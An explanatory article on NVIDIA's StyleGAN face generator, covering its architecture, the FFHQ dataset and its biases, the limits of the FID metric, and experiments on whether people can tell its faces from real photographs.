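# StyleGAN (2018) and whether its generated faces can be told from photographs

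## The face pictures of 2014 to 2018 and the release of StyleGAN

StyleGAN is a computer program that generates pictures, especially of the faces of people who do not exist. Tero Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila, researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, introduced it in December 2018 in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, which appeared in the 2019 proceedings of CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. They also introduced FFHQ, a new set of 70,000 face photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

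StyleGAN often gets the credit for making computer-generated faces indistinguishable from photographs. The technology news site Synced (2019) wrote in February 2019 that "most people can't distinguish its creations from photos of real people." Taken literally, this means that people sorting a mix of generated and real faces should do no better or worse than by guessing. Karras and colleagues claimed only that the average quality of the pictures was high and that the new design beat the older one on automatic scores.

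### How a GAN learns to make a face

*Generative Adversarial Nets* by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN uses two neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. The generator makes images, and the discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a real photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

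Nobody writes rules about noses or eyes into either network. Training goes in rounds. First the discriminator gets a batch of real photographs and a batch of generated images, and the training procedure nudges its numbers so that the photographs score a little higher and the generated images a little lower. Then the procedure nudges the generator's numbers so that its images score higher with the discriminator as it now stands. The generator never sees a photograph. All it receives is the direction in which to change. In symbols, the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

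$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real photograph, $z$ is the generator's input, $G(z)$ is the image it makes from $z$, and $D$ is the discriminator's probability that an image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase the sum and the generator to decrease it.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if both networks have enough capacity and the discriminator always reaches its optimum, the generated images end up with exactly the same distribution as the training photographs. The discriminator then outputs ½ for every image. In this theory, "indistinguishable" means that an ideal discriminator, not a person, cannot tell generated images from photographs, and the proof does not guarantee this result for actual networks. One common failure is that the generator turns many different inputs into the same picture.

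The input $z$ is the latent code, a list of random numbers from which the generator makes one image, so a new list gives a new face. Neighbouring codes give similar pictures. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) showed that moving step by step from one code to another turned one bedroom smoothly into a different one, and that moving along a line could change the direction of the head in pictures of faces. The codes in that paper had 100 numbers, while NVIDIA's face generators use 512.

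### Progressive GAN

The early GANs made small pictures, and larger ones were hard to generate. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) gave two reasons in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. A large image has more detail that the discriminator can use to identify it as generated, and when this is too easy, the discriminator's output stops giving the generator a useful direction. Large images also take up more memory, so each training step has to use fewer of them.

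Their system, Progressive GAN, avoids this by starting with tiny images. Both networks begin at 4 × 4 pixels, which can show little more than a patch of skin colour on a background. Once the discriminator has processed 800,000 real photographs shrunk to that size, the training procedure adds layers to both networks that double the image's width and height. The new layers fade in over the next 800,000 images to avoid disrupting what the smaller networks have learned, and then everything trains for another 800,000 before the next doubling. Eight doublings lead from 4 × 4 to 1024 × 1024. The networks learn the broad layout of a face early and the hair and skin later. Training is also much faster because much of it uses small images. The team got through about 6.4 million images in 96 hours and estimated that the same number would take about 520 hours without the growing.

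Karras and colleagues also needed better photographs, because almost all the public image sets that GAN researchers used had a resolution of 480 × 480 pixels or lower. They made CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 pictures at 1024 × 1024 from CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity photographs. The originals ranged from 43 × 55 pixels to 6732 × 8984, according to *Progressive growing of GANs for improved quality, stability, and variation* (2018), a post on the computer-science blog The Morning Paper. As part of the clean-up, they used a separate neural network to increase the resolution of the images. Training Progressive GAN on CelebA-HQ took four days on eight NVIDIA V100 graphics processors. Karras and colleagues wrote that "there is a long way to true photorealism," although for the celebrity faces "convincing realism may now be within reach."

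### Three figures that are easy to confuse

On 15 January 2019, about a month after the StyleGAN paper, Ian Goodfellow posted a row of five faces on Twitter with the words "4.5 years of GAN progress on face generation." Mathpix's *Generative Adversarial Networks* reproduces the post and its links to the five source papers. The faces came, in order, from Goodfellow's own 2014 GAN; DCGAN, with which Radford and colleagues stabilized the training of deeper networks; CoGAN, from *Coupled Generative Adversarial Networks* by Liu and Tuzel (2016); Progressive GAN; and StyleGAN.

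| System | Face photographs used for training | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| GAN (2014) | Toronto Face Database | not stated in the paper |
| DCGAN (2015) | about 350,000 face crops from web image searches | 64 × 64 for bedrooms; no separate figure for faces |
| CoGAN (2016) | CelebA celebrity photographs | 128 × 128 |
| Progressive GAN (2017) | CelebA-HQ, 30,000 celebrity photographs | 1024 × 1024 |
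| StyleGAN (2018) | FFHQ, 70,000 photographs from Flickr | 1024 × 1024 |

The steps in this row are less even than they look. The number of pixels increases 64-fold between CoGAN and Progressive GAN. Liu and Tuzel designed CoGAN to produce matching pairs, such as the same face with and without blond hair, a smile or glasses, more than to produce the most realistic face. Goodfellow and colleagues expressly did not claim that their 2014 samples were better than those of existing methods. The row follows one family of papers, so it doesn't necessarily show the best computer-made face of each year.

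A similar row appears in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), a report on how criminals, states and others might misuse AI. It came out in February, ten months before StyleGAN, and the caption credits the last of the four faces to the Progressive GAN paper. The report already describes synthetic images as "nearly indistinguishable from photographs".

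The third figure is from Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), which the World Economic Forum (2022) reprinted. It has nine images in three rows, one for each year from 2014 to 2022. StyleGAN is the fifth, in the centre. The sixth is from its successor, StyleGAN2, and the last three are from newer kinds of system, including generators that make pictures from written descriptions. The article also has a sentence about images that were "hard to differentiate from photographs", which refers to the first picture of the second row, again the 2017 Progressive GAN image.

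So both publications used the wording that people now associate with StyleGAN to describe its predecessor, whose makers had just called true photorealism a long way off. Dating the milestone by such phrases would place it in 2017.

### The release and the websites

The paper came out in December 2018 with a video of generated faces. NVIDIA released the code and the trained networks in February 2019. This release brought the faces to a wide public because people no longer had to spend a week training a network to make one.

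Philip Wang, a software engineer who had worked at Uber and had been studying AI on his own for six months, used NVIDIA's trained face network to build a website, thispersondoesnotexist.com. He announced it in a Facebook group on 11 February. The page showed a single face, with a new one at each reload. About 8 million people visited in the first weeks, according to *Why websites are churning out fake images of people (and cats)*, a CNN story carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL. The generator produced a new face every two seconds, according to the same story, so visitors who arrived at the same moment presumably saw the same person.

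Wang meant the site as a warning. PetaPixel's *This Website Generates AI Portraits of People Who Don’t Exist* (2019) quotes him as writing that he had decided to "dig into my own pockets and raise some public awareness for this ...", and that he chose faces because they are "most salient to our cognition". He told CNN that the danger was like that of phishing, where the people who fall for the trick are those who have never heard of it. Digital Trends traced the idea to a 2014 conversation between Wang and Goodfellow.

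My Modern Met's *This Website Uses AI Technology to Generate Faces That Aren’t Real* quotes Wang as saying that the network made each picture on the site "from scratch from a 512-dimensional vector", the latent code. By this account nobody picked out the good pictures first, so visitors could judge StyleGAN on something closer to its ordinary output than any printed figure offered. Their reactions were more mixed than the headlines. Synced found much praise for the realism, but also more than a few people who thought the faces a little creepy.

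Imitations followed within weeks. By the end of February, Synced had reported on sites showing kittens and rental apartments, and the writer Gwern Branwen had made one for anime portraits. Futurism had already remarked in its article on the paper that NVIDIA's cats "didn't turn out quite as well" as the people. Karras and colleagues called cats a difficult case because the poses, zoom and backgrounds vary so much. StyleGAN's success was with neatly framed portraits, as software had aligned and cropped all the FFHQ faces in the same way.

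Wang's site apparently switched from StyleGAN to StyleGAN2, since Our World in Data's source list places the site under the 2019 StyleGAN2 paper. Faces saved from the site in later years are therefore probably StyleGAN2 faces and poor evidence about the original program.

### How the press described the realism

Reporters were calling NVIDIA's generated faces photorealistic a year before StyleGAN. In 2017 Gizmodo described Progressive GAN's output as "truly photorealistic", and HotHardware covered the same system under the headline *NVIDIA Neural Network Generates Photorealistic Faces With Disturbingly Natural Results*. When StyleGAN was released, Futurism called the 2017 faces "distorted and unnatural".

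That reversal took little more than a year, which is a good reason not to rely on the adjective. Viewers seem to judge what looks like a photograph by the best fake they have seen so far.

News outlets differed on how realistic StyleGAN's faces were. BGR's *Nvidia’s AI can generate fake human faces that look 100% real* (2018), published a few days after the paper, made the strongest claim. Futurism wrote more cautiously that, at this rate, such faces "could become indistinguishable from reality." By late February, Synced was describing them as already indistinguishable to "most people". Wang told Motherboard that few people grasped how good AI would become at making images, a remark that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution repeated.

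### What a row of chosen pictures can show

A row of faces like Goodfellow's is strong evidence that the best output changed greatly. The GAN faces of 2014 were small and crude, while the best ones of 2018 could pass for portraits at a glance, and the difference is visible without statistics. The Morning Paper's *Large scale GAN training for high fidelity natural image synthesis* (2019) said that Goodfellow's rows "really bring home how fast things are improving", and that the networks in the face row had learned to make only faces.

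The row is weak evidence of each system's typical output, because it has only one picture per system and somebody chose it. The papers differ in how they selected the images they printed. Goodfellow and colleagues described theirs as "fair random draws, not cherry-picked". The main figure of the Progressive GAN paper shows selected images, with a larger set in an appendix. The StyleGAN paper has a page of faces that were not picked by hand, but they were generated from latent codes kept away from the extremes, which makes faces cleaner and less varied.

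The row of pictures also does not show whether the faces fool anyone. Viewers already know that every face is artificial, have no photographs to confuse with the generated ones, and usually see the pictures at a size that hides small faults. A test would have to show people generated faces and photographs without labels and count how often they identify them correctly.

The pictures from 2014 to 2018 don't show what caused the improvement, because the method, training photographs, resolution and computing power all changed over those years. The photographs matter a good deal, because Karras and colleagues noticed that some blurred or jagged faces from their network were faithful copies of flaws in the CelebA pictures. The closest to a fair comparison is between Progressive GAN and StyleGAN, which used the same image size and eight V100 processors. But the training set still changed from 30,000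 celebrity photographs to 70,000 more varied Flickr portraits, and the training time rose from four days to about a week.

Specialists had not agreed on a better measure, either. In April 2019, Odena wrote in *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks* of "widespread disagreement about how GANs should be evaluated", while new image generators were appearing almost too fast to follow.

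## How StyleGAN makes a face, and what its quality scores measure

Karras and colleagues kept the design of Progressive GAN's discriminator and rebuilt the generator. In earlier GANs, the latent code goes into the generator's first layer, and each later layer works only from the previous layer's output. StyleGAN uses the code to adjust every layer separately, from those that control the pose of the head to those that control the texture of the skin, and no longer feeds it into the first layer as input.

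### One face, from random numbers to pixels

A face starts as a latent code $z$, a list of 512 random numbers. The mapping network, a small network of eight layers, converts $z$ into another list of 512 numbers, $w$.

The image starts as a 4 × 4 grid with 512 numbers at each position. Training sets these 8,192 numbers, and afterwards they are the same for every face. Eighteen layers then build up the picture, two at each size from 4 × 4 to 1024 × 1024. Each layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps, which record how strongly different patterns are present at each position. The main operation is a convolution, which computes each new value from a small neighbourhood in the previous maps. After every convolution, the generator adds random noise and then applies a style. A last step turns the final maps into red, green and blue.

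A style consists of two numbers for each feature map, a scale and a bias, which each layer computes from $w$. The generator applies them through an operation called adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Here $x_i$ is one feature map, $\mu$ is its average, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation (a measure of spread), $y_{s,i}$ is the scale and $y_{b,i}$ is the bias. Suppose a map had only the four values 2, 4, 6 and 8, with a scale of 2 and a bias of 1. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Multiplying these by the scale and adding the bias gives −1.68, 0.11, 1.89 and 3.68.

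If the map had contained 20, 40, 60 and 80, the result would have been the same. This is why each style acts on only one convolution. The style makes some maps stronger and others weaker, which changes what the next convolution computes. The next AdaIN then resets the average and spread of every map, which removes the old scales and biases but keeps the patterns, and applies its own style.

Karras and colleagues showed what the styles control by taking those for some layers from one face and the rest from another:

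- Coarse styles, at 4 × 4 and 8 × 8, carried over the pose, face shape, general hair style and glasses.
- Middle styles, at 16 × 16 and 32 × 32, carried over smaller facial features, details of the hair style and whether the eyes were open.
- Fine styles, from 64 × 64 up, mainly carried over the colours and the fine texture.

To keep the layers independent of each other, the researchers used two codes for 90% of the images generated during training, switching from one code to the other at a random layer.

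The noise controls details that are random in real portraits too, such as the exact position of hairs, freckles and pores. With the same $w$ and new noise, the same person appears with the hairs in different places. Without any noise, the faces have a featureless, "painterly" look. Older generators had no separate noise input and had to produce this randomness from the latent code, which often left repeating patterns in the image. Noise could hardly control pose, because it varies independently from pixel to pixel and would make a head face several ways at once, which the discriminator would penalize.

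### Why there is a second code

The numbers in $z$ come from a fixed random distribution, and every draw has to produce a plausible face. Suppose the training photographs include almost no long-haired men. The distribution of $z$ has no gap where they would be, so the mapping from $z$ to the image has to curve so that almost no draw produces that combination. Hair length and sex become entangled, and a step in $z$ that should change only one also changes the other.

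$w$ doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can leave the missing combination empty and straighten out the rest. Karras and colleagues tested this by measuring how cleanly a flat boundary divides the codes by each of 40 attributes, such as whether the face is male or female. Lower scores are better, and the old generator's $z$ scored 10.78 while StyleGAN's $w$ scored 3.79.

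The same space makes truncation simple. Unusual faces are rare in the training photographs, so the generator makes them badly. Truncation moves each code towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

If one of the 512 numbers is 1.2 and its average is 0.2, then $\psi = 0.7$ changes it to 0.9. At $\psi = 1$ nothing changes, and at $\psi = 0$ every code gives the same average face. The paper used $\psi = 0.7$ for the layers up to 32 × 32 in its page of uncurated faces, but no truncation for any of its quality scores. The scores therefore measure a more varied and probably rougher set of faces than readers saw.

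### The photographs behind the faces

FFHQ determines what StyleGAN's faces look like. According to NVIDIA's download page for the collection, *ffhq dataset*, the company took the photographs from Flickr and used only those under permissive licences. Filters removed unsuitable pictures, and paid online workers removed the remaining statues, paintings and photos of photos. The set has more variety in age, ethnicity and background than CelebA-HQ, but NVIDIA acknowledges that it inherits "all the biases" of Flickr.

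Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) measured some of these biases in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*. Online workers labeled 1,000 random FFHQ photographs by perceived race, classing 69% as white, 4% as Black and 27% as neither. A StyleGAN2-ADA generator trained on FFHQ kept roughly this mix, but truncation at 0.5 reduced the share of Black faces from 4% to 0%. The workers also rated the more truncated images as higher in quality. Truncation therefore makes the faces more convincing but also removes people who are rare in the data, so a test on truncated faces covers a narrower population than FFHQ.

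*Uncovering Bias in Face Generation Models* (2023) found that generators trained on FFHQ produced more men than women and mostly people aged 20 to 40. NVIDIA's model card, *StyleGAN2 pretrained models*, lists the use of FFHQ as its step against unwanted bias. The discriminator can also add bias. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) reports that an official StyleGAN3 discriminator systematically gave lower scores to faces of certain races, and that imbalance in the photographs did not fully explain this.

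In *FFHQ Dataset*, Adam Harvey (2023) traced the faces in FFHQ to 14,522 Flickr accounts and found no explicit consent from the photographers or the people pictured. The photographers granted licences that allow reuse, but the people pictured may never have heard of them. About 12,600 of the faces belong to people under 18, according to age labels in a later version of the set. By August 2023, 7,734 of the photographs were no longer public on Flickr but remained in FFHQ. NVIDIA lets people ask for removal, but as Harvey points out, removal does not affect copies that others have downloaded, and a network already trained on a photograph would need retraining.

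Generated faces might also resemble people in the training set. *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (2021) shows clear matches from a GAN trained on part of VGGFace2, which has many pictures of the same people. The evidence for FFHQ is weaker. Tinsley and colleagues compared StyleGAN2 faces with FFHQ photographs using five face-recognition programs and found limited resemblance, though the programs disagreed. *Synthetic Iris Image Databases and Identity Leakage* (2025) reviews this work and adds that longer training led to more replication.

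The usual test for copying counts a match whenever a program's similarity score passes a threshold. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust that test. Nearly all the generated faces it examined matched someone in two large photo collections, even when the generators had never used the collection, because a large enough collection will include someone who resembles almost any face. The paper instead compares the distance from generated faces to the nearest real person with the distance between real people. A score of 50 means that the two distances are equal, and a higher score suggests copying. Six sets of faces from generators trained at least partly on FFHQ scored between 10.5 and 38.8 when compared with FFHQ. None of the six came directly from NVIDIA's 2018 network, but the result makes wholesale copying of FFHQ faces look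 unlikely.

### FID and the results table

The main score in the StyleGAN paper is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. To compute it, researchers run a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones, usually 50,000 of each, through Inception-V3. This is a network that had learned to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a big collection of labelled pictures. Just before its final answer, the network describes each image with 2,048 numbers. FID compares the averages of these numbers and the way they vary together:

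$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The $\mu$ terms are the averages for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images, the $\Sigma$ terms are tables of how the numbers vary together, and Tr adds up a table's diagonal. If each image were described by one number instead of 2,048, the formula would reduce to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones 6 and 1.5, the FID would be 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The second part penalizes a lack of variety, so truncation can worsen the score even when each face looks better.

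Karras and colleagues started from Progressive GAN and changed one group of things at a time:

| Version | FID on CelebA-HQ | FID on FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 7.79 | 8.04 |
| Tuned baseline | 6.11 | 5.25 |
| + mapping network and styles | 5.34 | 4.85 |
| + constant instead of the old input layer | 5.07 | 4.88 |
| + noise | 5.06 | 4.42 |
| + training on mixed codes (full StyleGAN) | 5.17 | 4.40 |

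The first row is Progressive GAN trained on the same photographs, so the table is a much fairer comparison than the two systems' published pictures. Most of the improvement on FFHQ had little to do with styles. The score fell by 3.64, and about three quarters of that drop (2.79) came from tuning the baseline. The tuning consisted of smoother resizing between layers, a different training objective, adjusted settings and a training run of 25 million images instead of 12 million. On CelebA-HQ, tuning accounted for a little under two thirds of the improvement.

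In another of the paper's experiments, adding the mapping network to the old generator without styles lowered the FFHQ score from 5.25 to 4.87, almost as much as adding the mapping network and styles together. The styles seem to have mattered more for control over the picture than for this measure of quality.

The scores are somewhat flattering for two reasons. Each score is the lowest from the whole training run, and the generated faces are compared with the training photographs, so a generator that simply copied those photographs would score very well. More importantly, the paper reports no test with human viewers. The paid workers cleaned up FFHQ and did not judge generated faces.

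### What the later versions repaired

*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, reported that most StyleGAN images contain blobs resembling water droplets. Even when the final image shows no blob, there is nearly always one in the generator's feature maps at resolutions of 64 × 64 and above.

They traced the blobs to AdaIN. Adding a spike of 100 as a fifth value to 2, 4, 6 and 8 raises the standard deviation from about 2.2 to 38, so after normalization the four original values lie about 17 times closer together than they would without the spike. A spike in one spot can therefore set the strength of the signal everywhere else, which AdaIN otherwise erases. The researchers hypothesized that the network had learned to get around the normalization this way, and the blobs did disappear when they removed it. StyleGAN2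 instead adjusts the weights of each convolution according to the expected average strength of its output. It doesn't measure the actual map, so a spike no longer changes the scaling elsewhere.

This repair changed the FFHQ score from 4.40 to 4.39. FID had barely registered a flaw that ran through practically every image.

StyleGAN2's other repair was to replace progressive growing, the method of starting with tiny images and adding layers. Progressive growing gave details preferred positions, so when a head turned, the teeth stayed aligned with the camera. StyleGAN2 trains the full network from the start and adds up image contributions from every size, though the small sizes still dominate early in training. This change and a redesigned discriminator lowered the score from 4.34 to 3.31. Karras and colleagues also noticed that the pictures looked more like sharpened 512 × 512 images than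 true 1024 × 1024 ones. Larger networks helped with this and lowered the final score to 2.84.

*Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) introduced StyleGAN2-ADA for training on small collections of photographs. When there are few photographs, the discriminator memorizes them and its output stops being useful to the generator. StyleGAN2-ADA therefore alters both the photographs and the generated images before the discriminator receives them, for instance by shifting, rotating or recolouring them. The generator still learns to make upright faces as long as the procedure skips each alteration often enough for upright to remain the most common orientation. The procedure strengthens the alterations automatically when the discriminator becomes too confident about the training photographs.

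*A Comprehensive Survey on Data-Efficient GANs in Image Generation* (2022) reports FID scores for StyleGAN2-ADA on FFHQ at 256 × 256 pixels. The method lowered FID from 49.68 to 10.96 with 5,000 photographs, and from 100.16 to 21.29 with 1,000. With all 70,000 photographs and their mirror images, however, every type of alteration made the results worse.

Karras, Aittala and colleagues introduced StyleGAN3 in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021). In videos made with StyleGAN2, hair and skin texture seemed glued to the screen while the head moved underneath. The cause was aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a grid of pixels cannot represent a signal properly. Faint traces of the grid survived each enlargement, and the network used them to tie details to particular pixels. StyleGAN3 filters out these traces at every layer. It also drops the noise and replaces the learned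 constant with a set of smooth waves that the generator can shift and rotate.

On FFHQ, StyleGAN3's two variants scored 2.79 and 3.07, against 2.70 for a slightly modified StyleGAN2. StyleGAN3 improved motion, so it is little evidence of progress in still portraits. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) describes bands in the skin texture of nearly every StyleGAN3 face in NVIDIA's own selection, a fault it did not find in StyleGAN2 images.

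### What FID misses on faces

The most detailed criticism of FID comes partly from StyleGAN's own makers. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) mapped which parts of a picture influence the score most. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so Inception-V3 classifies portraits by whatever else is in them, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. Across 50,000 StyleGAN2 images, FID was on average most sensitive to areas outside the face.

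They then showed how much FID can improve without better pictures. They drew 50,000 faces from a set of 250,000 made by StyleGAN2, favouring those that would lower FID. The score fell 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78, although the generator was the same and the chosen faces showed no clear improvement. For comparison, the advance from Progressive GAN to StyleGAN lowered FID by 45%. When they recomputed the distance with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, the same selection improved it by only 4%.

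This can also happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, a generator whose discriminator builds on a network trained on ImageNet, reached about the same FID on FFHQ as StyleGAN2 while producing many more distorted faces. In a subtler mismatch, Maluleke and colleagues found that three generators trained on different mixes of Black and white faces had almost identical scores, from 5.60 to 5.68, yet the workers tended to prefer images from the ones trained on more white faces.

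Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following a single training run and for judging small changes to one design, though less so for comparing very different systems. Progressive GAN and StyleGAN are closely related designs, so the drop in FID from 8.04 to 4.40 probably reflects better images. But FID compares whole collections of pictures, and there is no known score below which people stop noticing that a face is generated.

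## Experiments on whether people can tell the faces from photographs

Four months after the StyleGAN paper, *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people mistake StyleGAN's faces for photographs. The participants were workers recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

### A test of the 2018 version

Each worker judged 50 photographs from FFHQ and 50 StyleGAN faces, one at a time and with no time limit. The StyleGAN faces were drawn at random from a pool of 5,000, so the bad ones had not been filtered out. The score is the share of wrong answers, and guessing would give about 50%.

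At 1024 × 1024 pixels, the workers got 27.6% wrong when StyleGAN used truncation, which moves each face towards the average, and 19.0% wrong when it didn't. Both error rates are well below the 50% expected from guessing.

At 64 × 64 pixels, however, workers could not tell StyleGAN's faces from photographs. Their error rate was 50.7% for a network trained on small celebrity photographs, and they called 62% of its faces and 61% of the photographs real. Progressive GAN's error rate was 40.3%. Image size may not fully explain the StyleGAN result, because the small network was trained on different photographs, but a tiny image does hide most of the hair, teeth and background, where faults tend to show.

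Zhou and colleagues also flashed faces for between a tenth of a second and a full second, shortening the flashes after a run of right answers and lengthening them after mistakes. On average, workers needed about 0.36 seconds to tell truncated faces from photographs, and about 0.24 seconds for untruncated ones.

Truncation raised viewers' error rate although it worsened FID from 4.4 to 13.8. Viewers who judge one face at a time can hardly notice the lack of variety that worsens FID. At 64 pixels, StyleGAN's faces fooled more people than Progressive GAN's did, despite a much worse FID (131.7 versus 2.5).

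The test also made StyleGAN's faces easier to detect in other ways. Workers first had to pass a qualifying round by correctly identifying at least 65% of the photographs and at least 65% of the generated faces, which a person guessing at random has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing. They knew that exactly half the images were fake, and they earned two cents for each right answer. Casual viewers would presumably have made more mistakes, but the experiment can't show how many more.

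### StyleGAN2 and the 48% result

The best-known evidence that people can't tell generated faces from photographs comes from a study of StyleGAN2. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) generated 400 faces, 100 for each of four racial groups, and matched each with a similar-looking photograph from FFHQ. Each of 315 paid participants judged 128 of the 800 faces, and on average they got 48.2% right. Another 219 people, who first learned about common faults and got feedback after every face, got 59.0% right. Nightingale and Farid concluded that face generators had "passed through the uncanny valley", the zone in which almost-human figures make people uneasy.

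The overall accuracy of 48.2% combines different results for White faces and the rest. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *AI Hyperrealism*, separating the two. Participants had judged 69.5% of the White generated faces to be real, but only 52.2% of the White photographs. For the other groups, the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%. Participants were therefore right about 50% of the time on the other groups, which made up three quarters of the faces, and about 41% of the time on White faces. "Indistinguishable" is a good description of the results for the other groups, but not of those for White faces.

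### Hyperrealism

Miller and colleagues use the term hyperrealism for the second result, in which viewers call generated faces real more often than they call photographs real. Hyperrealism implies that viewers can distinguish the two kinds of face. If they saw no difference, they would score close to 50% over many trials. A score reliably below 50% means that they detect a difference but label the faces the wrong way round. If they swapped every answer, a score of 41% would become 59%.

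Researchers usually measure this with d′ ("d-prime"), because the share of fakes that a viewer catches depends partly on how readily that viewer answers "fake" to anything:

$$d' = z(\text{share of generated faces called fake}) - z(\text{share of photographs called fake})$$

Here $z$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The workers in the HYPE test called 71.6% of the truncated StyleGAN faces fake, and 26.8% of the photographs. The difference is 0.57 − (−0.62), or about 1.2. A viewer who leans towards "fake" raises both terms, so the lean cancels out. A score of zero means guessing, and Miller and colleagues calculated an average of −0.59 for the White StyleGAN2 faces.

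They then showed the White faces to 124 new viewers, all White Americans, and got much the same result. The viewers judged 65.9% of the generated faces and 51.1% of the photographs to be real, for a d′ of −0.49. Those who made the most errors on generated faces tended to be the most confident. The best viewer got only 80% right.

Miller and colleagues used a common model from psychology to explain why generated faces might look more real than real ones. The model treats faces as points in a space, with typical faces crowded around an average in the middle and distinctive ones further out. A generator learns most from the most common kinds of face, so they expected its output to fall near the middle too. They had 610 other people rate the faces on 14 qualities. The raters found the generated faces more average, familiar and attractive than the photographs, and less memorable. Viewers in the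 first experiment had apparently judged faces to be real when they were well-proportioned, familiar and forgettable, and the generated faces had more of these qualities. A program given only the ratings sorted the generated faces from the photographs with 94% accuracy, so people could perceive the differences.

The link to White faces would then come from FFHQ, whose mostly White photographs gave StyleGAN2 the most practice with such faces.

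Truncation could also be a cause, because it deliberately moves faces towards the average. Truncated faces fooled the HYPE workers more often than untruncated ones. The average is presumably closer to the White faces, which would fit the racial pattern. But neither Nightingale and Farid nor Miller and colleagues compared truncated with untruncated faces, so this is still a guess.

Some evidence also goes against the averageness account itself. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, located 478 points on each of 1,200 faces and measured how far each face was from the average real face of the same sex and race. The generated faces were a little closer to the average, but viewers were no worse at classifying the more average faces than the less average ones. If averageness does fool people, it's probably not averageness of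 shape, though skin, lighting or an overall impression of typicality could still matter.

### StyleGAN3, super-recognizers and training

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed StyleGAN3 faces to super-recognizers, who have exceptional face-recognition skills, and to two groups of ordinary viewers. Everyone judged 80 generated faces and 80 FFHQ photographs, with up to ten seconds per image.

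The two groups of ordinary viewers called 30% and 31% of the generated faces fake, and both had a d′ of about −0.5. Their averages imply that they called a little under half of the photographs fake. Super-recognizers called 41% of the generated faces fake and had a d′ of 0.02, which is about what guessing would produce.

All three groups leaned towards answering "real", so Gray and colleagues ran a second experiment that this bias could not affect. New viewers saw a generated face and a photograph side by side and had to pick the fake. Ordinary viewers were right 42% of the time. Super-recognizers were right 54% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance.

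Although the super-recognizers' average d′ in the first experiment was zero, some of them must have been separating the faces correctly while others had them backwards. With 80 faces of each kind, the standard deviation of their individual scores would have been about 0.2 if they had all been guessing, but it was 0.63.

Separate groups took the same tests after about five minutes of training. They looked at six generated faces with visible faults, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, practised on a few faces with feedback, and then looked at the faults again. On single faces, trained ordinary viewers caught 51% of the fakes and trained super-recognizers 64%. Only the super-recognizers beat chance, with a d′ of 0.74. The ordinary viewers performed at chance, whereas those without training had done worse than chance. Training helped both groups by about the same amount, which suggests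 that super-recognizers also use some cue other than the faults.

Gray and colleagues attribute the poor scores of untrained viewers to progress from StyleGAN2 to StyleGAN3, and point to an earlier experiment in which super-recognizers beat chance on StyleGAN2 faces. That explanation seems doubtful because three quarters of the faces they used were White, and Miller and colleagues had already found that viewers did worse than chance on White StyleGAN2 faces (d′ = −0.49). StyleGAN3 also mainly improved motion.

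Other attempts at training have had modest results. Gray and colleagues describe an experiment by Bray and colleagues in which three kinds of training led to about 60% correct answers, compared with 51% without training, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, trained some of their 184 participants to check the ears, eyes, lower face, forehead and hair in turn. The trained participants identified more StyleGAN2 and diffusion faces as fake than the others did, but they also called more real photographs fake, so some of their apparent skill may have been greater suspicion.

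### Faces from newer generators

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, have largely replaced GANs since 2021, but their faces don't always fool people more often. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues showed 172 young adults 20 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, and 20 FFHQ photographs, for 2.75 seconds each. The participants got 65.5% right, with a d′ of 0.85. They judged about 43% of the generated faces and about 74% of the photographs to be real, the opposite of hyperrealism.

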